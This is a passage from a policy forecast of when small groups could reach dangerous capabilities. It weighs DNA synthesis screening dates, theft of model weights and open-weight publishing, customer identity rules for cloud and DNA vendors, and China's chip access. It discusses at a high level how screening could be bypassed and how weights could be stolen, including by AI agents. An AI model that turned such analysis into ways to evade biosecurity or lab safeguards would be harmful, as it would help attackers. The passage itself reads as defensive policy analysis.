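The DNA result is the easiest to overturn. If the rules arrive in March 2028 and the machine in September, the useful life is six months, so a seven-month delay in the law makes it negative. A cheaper machine matters more to groups with little money. If one cost $20,000 in 2030 instead of $190,000, their exit date would come about nine years earlier. Building screening into every machine from its first sale would help defenders more than a change in any of these dates, because a faster or cheaper machine would no longer provide a bypass by itself.

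A laboratory's gate on a new model would be useless if someone stole the model on the day it was finished and published it. The AI Futures Project says that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against today's AI agents, so this is a serious possibility. The gate would last much longer if the few companies that publish the best open-weight models stopped doing so. New abilities would then reach small groups only through theft, a volunteer training run or another developer willing to publish, and the current lags would no longer help predict when.

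For payments, the change that matters is outside the payment system. If a law required cloud hosts and DNA vendors to identify every customer, ether transfers would be as hard to stop as before, but paying would no longer be enough to get the goods. The law would have less effect on purchases from people who sell stolen passwords or hijacked computers, since those sellers would ignore it.

China's access to advanced chips depends on either lithography or American policy. A working Chinese EUV machine in 2028, the Chinese government's target, would let China do without foreign suppliers for its largest projects earlier than it otherwise could. American exports of three million H200s would close much of the present gap sooner, but leave China dependent on further sales. Changes in the supply of new chips would have little effect on small groups, because they can use old ones. Identity checks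 by the owners of existing data centres would affect these groups much more, and immediately.
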